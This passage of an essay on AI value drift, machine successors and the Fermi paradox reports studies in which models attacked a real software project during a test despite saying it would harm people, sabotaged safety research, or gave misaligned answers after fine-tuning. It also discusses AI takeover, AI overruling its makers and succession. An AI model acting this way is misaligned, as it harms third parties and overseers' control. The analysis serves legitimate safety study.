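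The calculation assumes that every redesign is equally risky, but real lineages would probably differ. Suppose half of them have an architecture that keeps the rule with probability 0.9999 at each redesign, and the other half have one that keeps it with probability 0.99. If every lineage had the average probability, 0.99495, only 0.6 per cent would still have the rule after a thousand redesigns. With the two architectures, about 45 per cent would have it, nearly all of them from the reliable half. A value that has already lasted a long time is therefore more likely to survive further redesigns than the simple formula implies.

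Lineages may also fail together. If a thousand colonies all install the same updates from home, one faulty update can remove the rule from all of them at once. If each update has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the rule, then after a thousand shared updates there is a 37 per cent chance that every colony still has it and a 63 per cent chance that none does. The average share of colonies that keep the rule is the same as before, but an inhabited planet in that region would find its thousand neighbours either all safe or all dangerous.

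Error correction can improve the odds enormously. Suppose that a machine keeps three separate copies of the rule and that a redesign spoils each copy with probability 0.01. After every redesign the machine compares the copies and restores whichever version the majority agree on. It loses the rule only if at least two copies go wrong together:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The chance of keeping the rule through a thousand redesigns rises from 0.004 per cent to about 74 per cent. With five copies it is 99 per cent.

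Copies of a rule protect only against errors that affect them separately. If one redesign in a thousand changes how the machine understands every copy, the chance of keeping the rule through a thousand redesigns can't exceed 37 per cent, however many copies there are. This kind of error seems likely in a mind that rewrites itself. For example, the wording of a rule against taking inhabited land might remain unchanged after the machine had come to believe that only machines can inhabit anything.

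Machines might also restore a rule to neighbours that have lost it. If 1 per cent of the lineages that have the rule lose it at each round of redesigns, and 9 per cent of those without it get it back, the share that has it settles at

0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90 per cent

and stays there. But somebody has to want to restore it. As *Value is Fragile* puts it, once such values shatter, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back".

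Bostrom gives a reason to think that machines would try to preserve their values. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still has that goal later, so most agents have a reason to protect their final goals from change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It would give machines a reason to keep something like Moravec's rarely amended constitutions, even if they felt no attachment to their makers.

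He also lists exceptions. A machine might change its goals to make itself a more trustworthy trading partner, to please others who care about what it wants, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent. It might also delete a goal that takes up more memory and processing power than the goal is likely to be worth. Machines that had not met their makers for 10,000 years might drop a long and detailed set of rules about caring for them, but only if memory or processing power were scarce, and a machine the size of a moon would surely have enough to keep the rules.

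Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a scenario in which an AI agent has a long-term memory that lets it learn new research topics over several months. Sometimes the agent thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values, and at other times it notices that its attitude to something like democracy has changed without knowing why. At first its developers can see when this happens and quickly retrain it. Only an outside observer with their own standards could call some of these changes improvements and others faults. Error correction alone would reverse them all, just as it would have preserved slavery in Aristotle's household.

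### Evidence from trained models

Error correction preserves bad values as faithfully as good ones, so the values machines learn in the first place matter a great deal. AI researchers can study this learning directly in today's models.

A small change in training may alter an AI much more than anyone intended. In a 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and some proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

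The comparison suggests that the model learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it. If values are connected like this, a redesign wouldn't simply keep or lose each one separately, and one careless change might disturb many of them. Good conduct in one area might also make good conduct elsewhere more likely, but this experiment didn't test that.

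Another difficulty is that a model's conduct can differ from its opinions. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. The institute wanted to know whether the model had acted in ignorance.

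To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. They stopped just before the harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work that suggested or stated that the target was a real person outside the test. Then they let the model continue, and separately asked it about the person and the limits of its task. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that going ahead would be harmful and beyond what the test allowed. But even with all 16, it went ahead in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

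Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. Between 11 and 57 per cent of each model's attack runs included any explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the person was part of the simulation. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

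Such results challenge the expectation that machines will inherit values by learning from human culture. Mythos 5 had learned enough to recognise the harm and say so. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long and difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of the training to check this. A successor would face long and difficult tasks throughout its existence, and its makers might not be there to question it. Makers who judged successors by interviewing them could easily approve machines that would not act on the values they stated.

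The study shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen among machines in general. The researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests of this kind, and they chose a situation in which they already knew one model had behaved badly. The large differences between models also suggest that the problem isn't built into all machine minds. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be undergoing an alignment test. It may have behaved well because it suspected a test, which wouldn't show that developers had solved the problem or that the model had inherited their values.

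Other tests have had better results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four leading models act as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research, although two of the models often refused to help with it. In later UK AISI tests, one newer model, Mythos Preview, continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to do so. The institute warns that it tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have known they were being tested.

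These comparisons between versions are the closest anyone has come to measuring value drift in machines, and they show conduct getting both worse and better within one company's products. But people designed and tested each version and could withdraw it, so the comparisons are evidence about machines that are domesticated, in Boudry's sense. Extraterrestrial makers might also train their machines in an entirely different way, or copy their own brains.

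If a value survived a thousand redesigns in a row, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk of losing it was below about three in a thousand per redesign. A lineage redesigned once a century would need a risk as low as one in 14 million per redesign to have an even chance of keeping the value for a billion years. To show with the same confidence that the risk was that low, the makers would have to observe about 43 million redesigns without a failure. This would take 4.3 billion years, or 4,300 years if they could run a million test lineages side by side.

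## Loss of control and unwilling replacement in work of 2023 to 2026

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that almost every technological species collapses within a century or two because of AI, which would explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. He calls AI a possible Great Filter, a step so improbable that few lineages get from dead matter to lasting expansion through space. The term comes from Robin Hanson, according to *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), a Centauri Dreams commentary on the paper.

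Garrett describes two ways the collapse could happen. Rival groups might weaponize AI before it is superintelligent, and automated decisions might then escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the AI and the civilisation that built it. Alternatively, a superintelligence might decide that living beings use too much energy and space, and eliminate its "parent biological civilisation", for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

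He doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because a superintelligence would gain little from a partner that thinks slowly, ages quickly and needs constant maintenance. That is a good reason for a machine not to want a merger, but Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to start merging on their own initiative, before any machine could refuse.

Garrett puts more hope in settling other planets. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster, and people could test dangerous systems in isolated places. But he expects superintelligence within decades and self-sufficient colonies perhaps only after centuries, so the colonies would come too late. They might also protect people less than he suggests. Distance protects well against an epidemic or a war on the home planet, but Garrett also writes that machines would be especially well adapted to space, so a hostile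 machine could follow the colonists more easily than they could flee.

### Machines that outlive their victims

Garrett takes the first three factors of the Drake equation to multiply to about 0.1, and adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the next three together. This gives

N ≈ 0.01 L,

so if L is 100 to 200 years, only one or two civilisations are transmitting in the Galaxy at any time. He notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller for the factors involving life and intelligence. If they are right, the Galaxy would be silent without any help from AI.

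The formula also treats Garrett's two disasters alike, although they would leave very different evidence. A nuclear war that destroyed everything would leave nobody to transmit, but a superintelligence that killed its makers with a virus would still have their transmitters, power stations and rockets. A commenter called turchin raised this problem under Raiden's *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (2016), eight years before Garrett's paper, writing that an AI might fail for many reasons but could build self-reproducing probes first.

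Garrett agrees that a postbiological civilisation could spread throughout the Galaxy, and he counts the absence of any sign of one as support for his filter. The filter must therefore almost always stop the machines as well as their makers. His formula implies that a new civilisation appears about once a century, or a hundred million in ten billion years. If one in a million left behind machines that lasted for a billion years, ten sets of such machines would exist today. An even chance that no civilisation ever left any would require each civilisation's probability of leaving them to be no more than about one in 144 million.

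One reply is that we would have little warning of expanding machines. If they set out from 10,000 light-years away at 90 per cent of the speed of light, they would arrive about 1,100 years after the light from their departure. We could also exist only in a region that they had not yet taken over. Ivliev describes a model by Hanson and colleagues that uses this selection effect to explain why no expanding civilisation has reached us. But if a hundred million civilisations have come and gone, machines from some of the early ones have had billions of years to get here. The reply therefore works only if expanding machines are rare, and they would not become rare through a filter that kills only their makers.

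### A detection window for any kind of successor

A year later, in *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) allowed for a different outcome, in which a postbiological civilisation might emerge and go on expanding "even if control proves elusive". Garrett described this civilisation as "liberated from its human origins", though people who had lost control of it would probably not see it that way.

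He argued that such civilisations could be common and long-lived but hard to detect, because they would soon stop using any technology we can recognise. In 1973 Carl Sagan had suggested that a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of us might already be undetectable. Garrett replaced this fixed limit with one that depends on how fast technology improves. Assuming exponential growth, he used the same formula for the detectable period as *SETI's blind spot*:

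τ = ln(K_max / K_min) / α.

Garrett guessed that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable, at K_min, and becoming obsolete, at K_max. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, which gives these results:

| Time for technology to double | α per year | Detectable period, τ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years |
| 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years |
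| 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 | About 20 years |

The last row shows Garrett's case of self-improving machines. The lengths of the periods depend much more on the growth rate than on his guess of a millionfold improvement. Even an improvement of 10¹⁵ would make each period only two and a half times as long. Garrett admits that individual technologies level off and that waste heat limits how much energy a planet can use. He relies on new technologies taking over as old ones slow down, and expects AI to speed up all of them.

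The formula gives the same result whether people hand control to machines voluntarily or machines seize it. If technology doubles every five years, the planet is detectable for about 100 years in either case. Garrett says that AI will accelerate a civilisation "whether guided or emergent".

His two papers predict the same number of detectable civilisations, one or two, which is 0.01 multiplied by a period of 100 to 200 years. In the first paper, this period is a civilisation's lifetime before it destroys itself, while in the second it is the time a civilisation stays detectable before moving on to something better. An astronomer who finds no signals therefore can't tell whether the Galaxy's civilisations have died out or are thriving undetected.

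The formula could still indirectly favour histories in which a society decides to slow down. Garrett mentions moratoriums on technologies that people consider unsafe, and points out that searches are biased towards civilisations that develop slowly. If half of all civilisations doubled their technology every century and the other half every five years, about 95 per cent of those detectable at any moment would be slow. We would therefore be more likely to find species that had slowed their research to keep control of their machines than species that had not. But slowness alone would not show that a species had made this choice, since a shortage of metal could have the same effect.

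The window doesn't fully resolve the objection to Garrett's earlier paper either. He recommends looking for structures built around stars, which could remain visible for millions of years whatever replaced radio. Machines that had killed their makers and kept expanding might well build such structures. To explain why we have seen none, he would have to assume that the machines avoid large construction projects as well as old-fashioned transmitters. He also allows that an advanced AI might build more powerful beacons instead of abandoning them, which would lengthen the detectable period.

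Like Rees, Garrett accepts that humanity may be only a brief phase. He wonders whether human intelligence will still exist when somebody finds a signal, and suggests that our machines may search for machines built by another civilization.

### What the word "civilisation" counts

Garrett's formula also gives very different numbers depending on what counts as one civilisation. Take a species that transmits for 1,000 years before machines replace it. If the civilisation ends with the species, then

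N = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.

If the machines carry on transmitting for a billion years and count as the same civilisation, then

N = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000.

The number of species, their lifespans and their machines are the same in both calculations. Only the definition has changed.

The larger number, ten million civilisations, is almost no guide to how many of the founding species survive. If every species dies when its machines take over, only about ten of those civilisations still contain members of their founding species. If one species in a hundred lives on beside its machines for the full billion years, about 100,000 do. If every species lives on, all ten million do. An astronomer could announce a Galaxy with ten million civilisations in any of these cases, and a listener would probably assume that all the founding species were still alive.

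The larger number is still the right one for planning a radio survey, because it includes every working transmitter. But a reader told that civilisations typically last a billion years might conclude that ours has good prospects, even though the figure would be the same if every species died within 1,000 years.

### Popov's rational advisers

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026 that AI could keep the Galaxy quiet without killing anybody. In Ivliev's account of the argument, people delegate more strategic decisions to AI as their civilisation becomes too complex for them to manage. Popov argues that settling the Galaxy appeals to people mainly for prestige or romance, and that a rational AI would see little point in it.

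Whether the people have lost control depends on how the AI prevents the settlement. Suppose a planet's inhabitants want to send an expedition to another star, and their AI adviser calculates that it would cost a tenth of the planet's output for a century and bring back nothing of use. If the inhabitants hear this and vote to stay at home, they have decided for themselves with good advice, but if the AI refuses to build the ship, it has overruled them. Astronomers elsewhere would see no expedition in either case.

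An AI that had fully inherited its makers' values might well build the ship. The desire to do something grand is also a value, and an obedient machine would find the most efficient way to satisfy it. Popov's explanation therefore works best if people listen to reason, or if the machines leave out some of their makers' values. He could reply that people often regret what they do for prestige, and that an AI which holds them back is serving their deeper wishes. A good adviser does sometimes understand those wishes better than the person advised, but people who cannot overrule an adviser have no way to find out when it is wrong.

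Ivliev traces the worry about delegation to Rudolf Albrecht, who wrote in 1988, the year *Mind Children* was published, that technological knowledge could outgrow what any individual can understand and control. Albrecht thought that people might become passengers in the systems they had built to conquer space. People in that position would lack control even if they had entered it willingly and benefited from it.

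### Ivliev's backups

Ivliev accepts that AI would reject flags and empires, but denies that it would stay at home. "Rationality is goal-relative", he writes, and a civilisation that wants to survive has a good reason to send copies of its knowledge to other stars. The case for these backups depends on that goal and does not follow from rejecting prestige, although Universe Today combined the two arguments in a report that June as if it did.

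Ivliev imagines probes of about ten kilograms travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Launching one takes 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in Earth's orbit could gather in a few hours. By launching one probe a year for 10,000 years, a civilisation could reach each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, the probes would occupy between a million and a billion sites within a few million years. They might carry scientific records, genomes, embryos and instructions for rebuilding ecosystems.

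He expresses the reason for sending them as

pV > c.

Here p is the chance per billion years that a local disaster destroys a civilisation without backups, c is the share of its energy budget that the backups use, and V is the value it places on its survival and heritage, where 1 is the value of the whole energy budget. If c is one in a billion and p is one in ten, the backups are worthwhile when V is more than one hundred-millionth. The inequality leaves out the chance that a backup works, but even if only one in a thousand worked, the backups would still be worthwhile when V is more than one hundred-thousandth.

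The argument requires only slight concern for the makers, but it does require some, because V depends on what the decision-maker cares about. A machine that had outlived its makers and still cared about them slightly might include their genomes, since this would take very few extra resources. A machine that did not care about them could value its own survival just as much and launch the same number of probes, carrying only copies of itself.

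If the launching civilisation kept "termination authority" over its probes, it could stop the runaway copying that Sagan and Newman feared. Slow reproduction makes this more plausible. Growing from 10,000 probes to a billion takes about 17 doublings, so if the growth took three million years, a new generation would appear roughly every 180,000 years. An order to stop would reach the nearest probes within a century and could cross the whole Galaxy in about 100,000 years, before the next generation appeared. The civilisation would still have to notice that something was wrong, and the probes would have to obey the order.

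Ivliev doesn't say who at home would give the order. His first requirement for a civilisation at this stage is an AI that can manage off-planet projects without continuous human supervision, and he expects this "strategic AI" to treat uncontrolled copying as a major risk. The launching civilisation may therefore have full authority over its probes even if its founders have no authority over the AI that commands them.

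He does recognise the danger, suggesting that the most important filter may be the combined difficulty of AI alignment, governance and independent industry in space, and he says that civilisations which pass it must be stable. But the six capabilities in his definition of a successful civilisation are all technical, such as autonomous robots, local mining and interstellar launches. Machines that had overthrown their makers could have all six, and would meet the definition if they also wanted backups.

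### Predictions that depend on values

Other predictions about probes depend on the probes' values to different degrees, even within a single paper. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) suggests searching the Moon for unusual isotope ratios left by nuclear reactors that probes had built from lunar rock. The reactors would leave the same residue whether or not the probes served anyone. Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift there in exchange for the resources it took, perhaps a universal constructor that we could reach only once our technology was good enough. A probe would leave such a gift only if it believed in giving something in return for what it took, even to owners who had not yet evolved.

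The following table compares what the predictions require.

| Prediction | Author | Requires the makers' values? | Requires the makers' control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are detectable for only decades or centuries | Garrett, 2025 | No | No |
| AI rejects expansion for prestige | Popov | No, and it may require dropping some of them | No |
| Machines send copies of themselves to other stars | Ivliev | No, a wish to survive is enough | No |
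| Probes preserve the makers' genomes and culture | Ivliev | At least a little regard for the makers | No, if the regard lasts |
| Probes stop copying when the makers order it | Ivliev | Obedience is enough | Yes |
| Reactors leave isotopes on the Moon | Ellery | No | No |
| A probe leaves payment for what it took | Ellery | Some rule of fair exchange, whoever it came from | No |

An astronomer who found a capsule of alien embryos would learn something about the values of whoever packed it. The discovery would not show that the machines' makers had stayed in charge, because the machines might have preserved the embryos after driving the species to extinction, as museums keep the skins of extinct birds.

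Ellery thinks a self-reproducing probe needs a capable AI that its designers have constrained from doing harm, which he calls "an ethical AI". He also argues that if every human life is good, then spreading the "human" species, "in whatever form that may be", increases the good. He cites Bostrom's 2003 estimate that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people, so each second of delay in colonising it loses 10¹⁴ potential lives.

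Used on its own, this sum takes no account of consent. About eight billion people are alive now, and dividing that by 10¹⁴ gives 0.00008 seconds. If only the total number of lives mattered, it would be worth replacing everyone on Earth against their will to bring the colonisation forward by a ten-thousandth of a second. Ellery does not draw this conclusion, and Bostrom argued from the same figures that avoiding extinction matters far more than speed. But someone who accepts both the sum and the idea that machines are a form of the human species needs a separate principle to explain why the people now living should have any say.

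### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, has argued that people should accept being succeeded by AI. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, he said we should prepare for the change instead of fearing it. He quoted Moravec's description of machines as our progeny and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient.

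In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton explained why he thinks succession is inevitable. He argued that humanity has no government or shared view that decides how the world should be run. He expected researchers to eventually work out how intelligence functions and not to stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that either AI or people enhanced by it will succeed us.

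The last step in Sutton's argument resembles MacGowan and Ordway's claim that intelligence brings control. Both are weak because an intelligent machine may not want power or may have no means of getting it. Sutton can answer that if many developers build many machines, some of the machines will seek power, and those will tend to get it. This answer strengthens his case but also turns it into a prediction about competition, which machines could win without being admirable.

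His first premise also makes consent harder to obtain. If nobody can speak for humanity, nobody can stop the development of successors or agree to it on humanity's behalf. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, but it is hard to see how a change could be both inevitable and fully voluntary. People might still negotiate the terms of a change they cannot refuse, but that would not mean they had agreed to the change itself.

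Sutton also said that it feels like a choice whether to be proud of the machines as our offspring or horrified by them as strangers. *Imagining the Alien* instead calls AI "effectively an alien intelligence" that people have created on their own planet. Both descriptions start from the fact that people built the machines. Calling the machines offspring may change how people feel about giving up power, but it does not mean that people have agreed to give it up.

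### What parents agree to

If artificial minds are like children, their makers may seem to need no one else's consent to create them. A couple don't need their neighbours' permission to have a baby, and nobody asks the older generation to approve the younger one before it takes over.

A couple can decide by themselves to have a child because one baby changes little for other people. It is born helpless, grows up under existing laws, and becomes one adult among billions. If the child would be running the country within a year, other citizens would reasonably want a say. A laboratory that builds a successor to humanity makes that kind of decision for everyone, including people who have never heard of the laboratory.

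Families also have rules about when children may take over. A daughter may inherit her father's house when he dies, or he may give it to her earlier. If he becomes confused and she wants to manage his money, in many countries she must show a court that he can't manage it himself, and the court can later reverse its decision. It isn't enough for her to be cleverer than he is or better with money. Under these rules, Sutton's greater beings would have no right to their makers' property merely because they were greater.

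Defenders of succession can reasonably reply that nobody voted on the printing press or the steam engine, though both changed the lives of people who had not asked for them. If such changes had needed everyone's agreement, a single objector could have stopped them, and most of us would be worse off. The machines' consent may matter too. If they are persons, keeping them in permanent service so that people can stay in charge would need at least as strong a justification as succession would.

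This rules out giving every person a veto, but there are many other ways to consult people. Governments hold referendums, sign treaties, and sometimes try a change in one place before adopting it everywhere. People could also change their minds after adopting the steam engine. Displaced workers could still organise and vote, and parliaments later passed factory laws. A handover to successors might remove people's means of correcting it. The claims of conscious machines are a good reason to treat them decently, or to be careful about creating them, but two peoples can each have rights without either having to give way.

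### Losing influence without a revolt

Sutton asks whether people should embrace succession, but they may not notice it happening. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence through many small changes, without a machine rebellion or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, one of the main reasons these systems serve human needs disappears.

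An invented country shows how this could work. Its government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and 20 per cent from taxes on companies. A general strike would quickly ruin it, so ministers listen to workers. Forty years later, AI does most of the work, and taxes on wages supply only 5 per cent of revenue. People can still legally strike, but a strike would barely reduce revenue. Elections continue, but most campaign money now comes from automated companies, and AI systems write most of the news voters read and draft the laws their representatives pass. People still have all their rights but can get much less by using them.

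The changes reinforce one another. A company that grows rich through automation can lobby for rules that favour more automation, and a culture full of AI companions and AI-written stories may make those rules seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the resulting loss of control could be permanent, and that aligning each AI system with its user would not necessarily prevent it. Every company might have a perfectly obedient AI and still lay off workers because its competitors had done so.

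The best reply is that property and votes can protect people who contribute no labour. Pensioners don't work, yet in many democracies they are among the most powerful voters, and governments are afraid to cut their benefits. Wealthy heirs who have never had a job have influence too. People with loyal AI advisers might also notice the danger much earlier than people in the past could have, and the advisers could help them organise against it.

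This shows that disempowerment is not inevitable if the institutions that uphold property and votes stay loyal to people. But today's pensioners live among workers who are their children and who expect to grow old themselves, and the police and soldiers who enforce the law are also human. Nobody knows whether the right to vote would last for centuries if every voter were economically a pensioner. Good advice from AI would help only if people could act on it together. A company might still automate after its AI correctly warned that automation would weaken democracy, because refusing alone would bankrupt the company without protecting democracy.

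Consent is especially hard to find in such a history. Moravec's buyers of household robots each decided to buy one, though none of them decided on succession. Most people in the invented country need not buy or approve anything before they find, one year, that they no longer matter to anyone who makes decisions. If they then wanted to withdraw any agreement they had once given, a strike or an election might not be enough. Garrett's detection window for the planet would depend only on how fast its technology had grown in the meantime.

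### Why stories of succession appeal

Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, later asked why people come to welcome their own replacement. In his 2025 essay "The Memetics of AI Successionism", he argues that thinking about the risks of AI is painful, particularly for people building AI. A programmer may love her work and also suspect that it could lead to human extinction. Believing that replacement is good, heroic or unavoidable would relieve the conflict without requiring her to stop. Kulveit expects such beliefs to spread because they bring relief, whether or not they are true.

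The term "mind children" fits this explanation well because it lets someone who fears that machines will displace humanity think of the displacement as parenthood, which most people regard as good. The idea is less comforting if they ask whether the rest of humanity agreed to it.

A supporter of Sutton could fairly reply that explaining why people like an idea doesn't show that it is false. Parents have strong emotional reasons to believe that their children will outlive them, and they are usually right. If such explanations did refute ideas, they would also refute those of the other side. Stories of extinction spread because fear attracts attention, and the belief that humans must always stay in charge flatters humans.

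Kulveit's explanation is more useful as a reason to check the comforting idea for gaps. It also applies less well to the astronomers. Garrett and Rees don't build AI for a living, and Garrett urges strict regulation of it in his first paper. Machine successors appeal to SETI researchers because they offer an explanation for the silence and suggest new places to look. An astronomer could adopt the idea for that reason alone, along with the word "progeny", without wanting anyone to be replaced.
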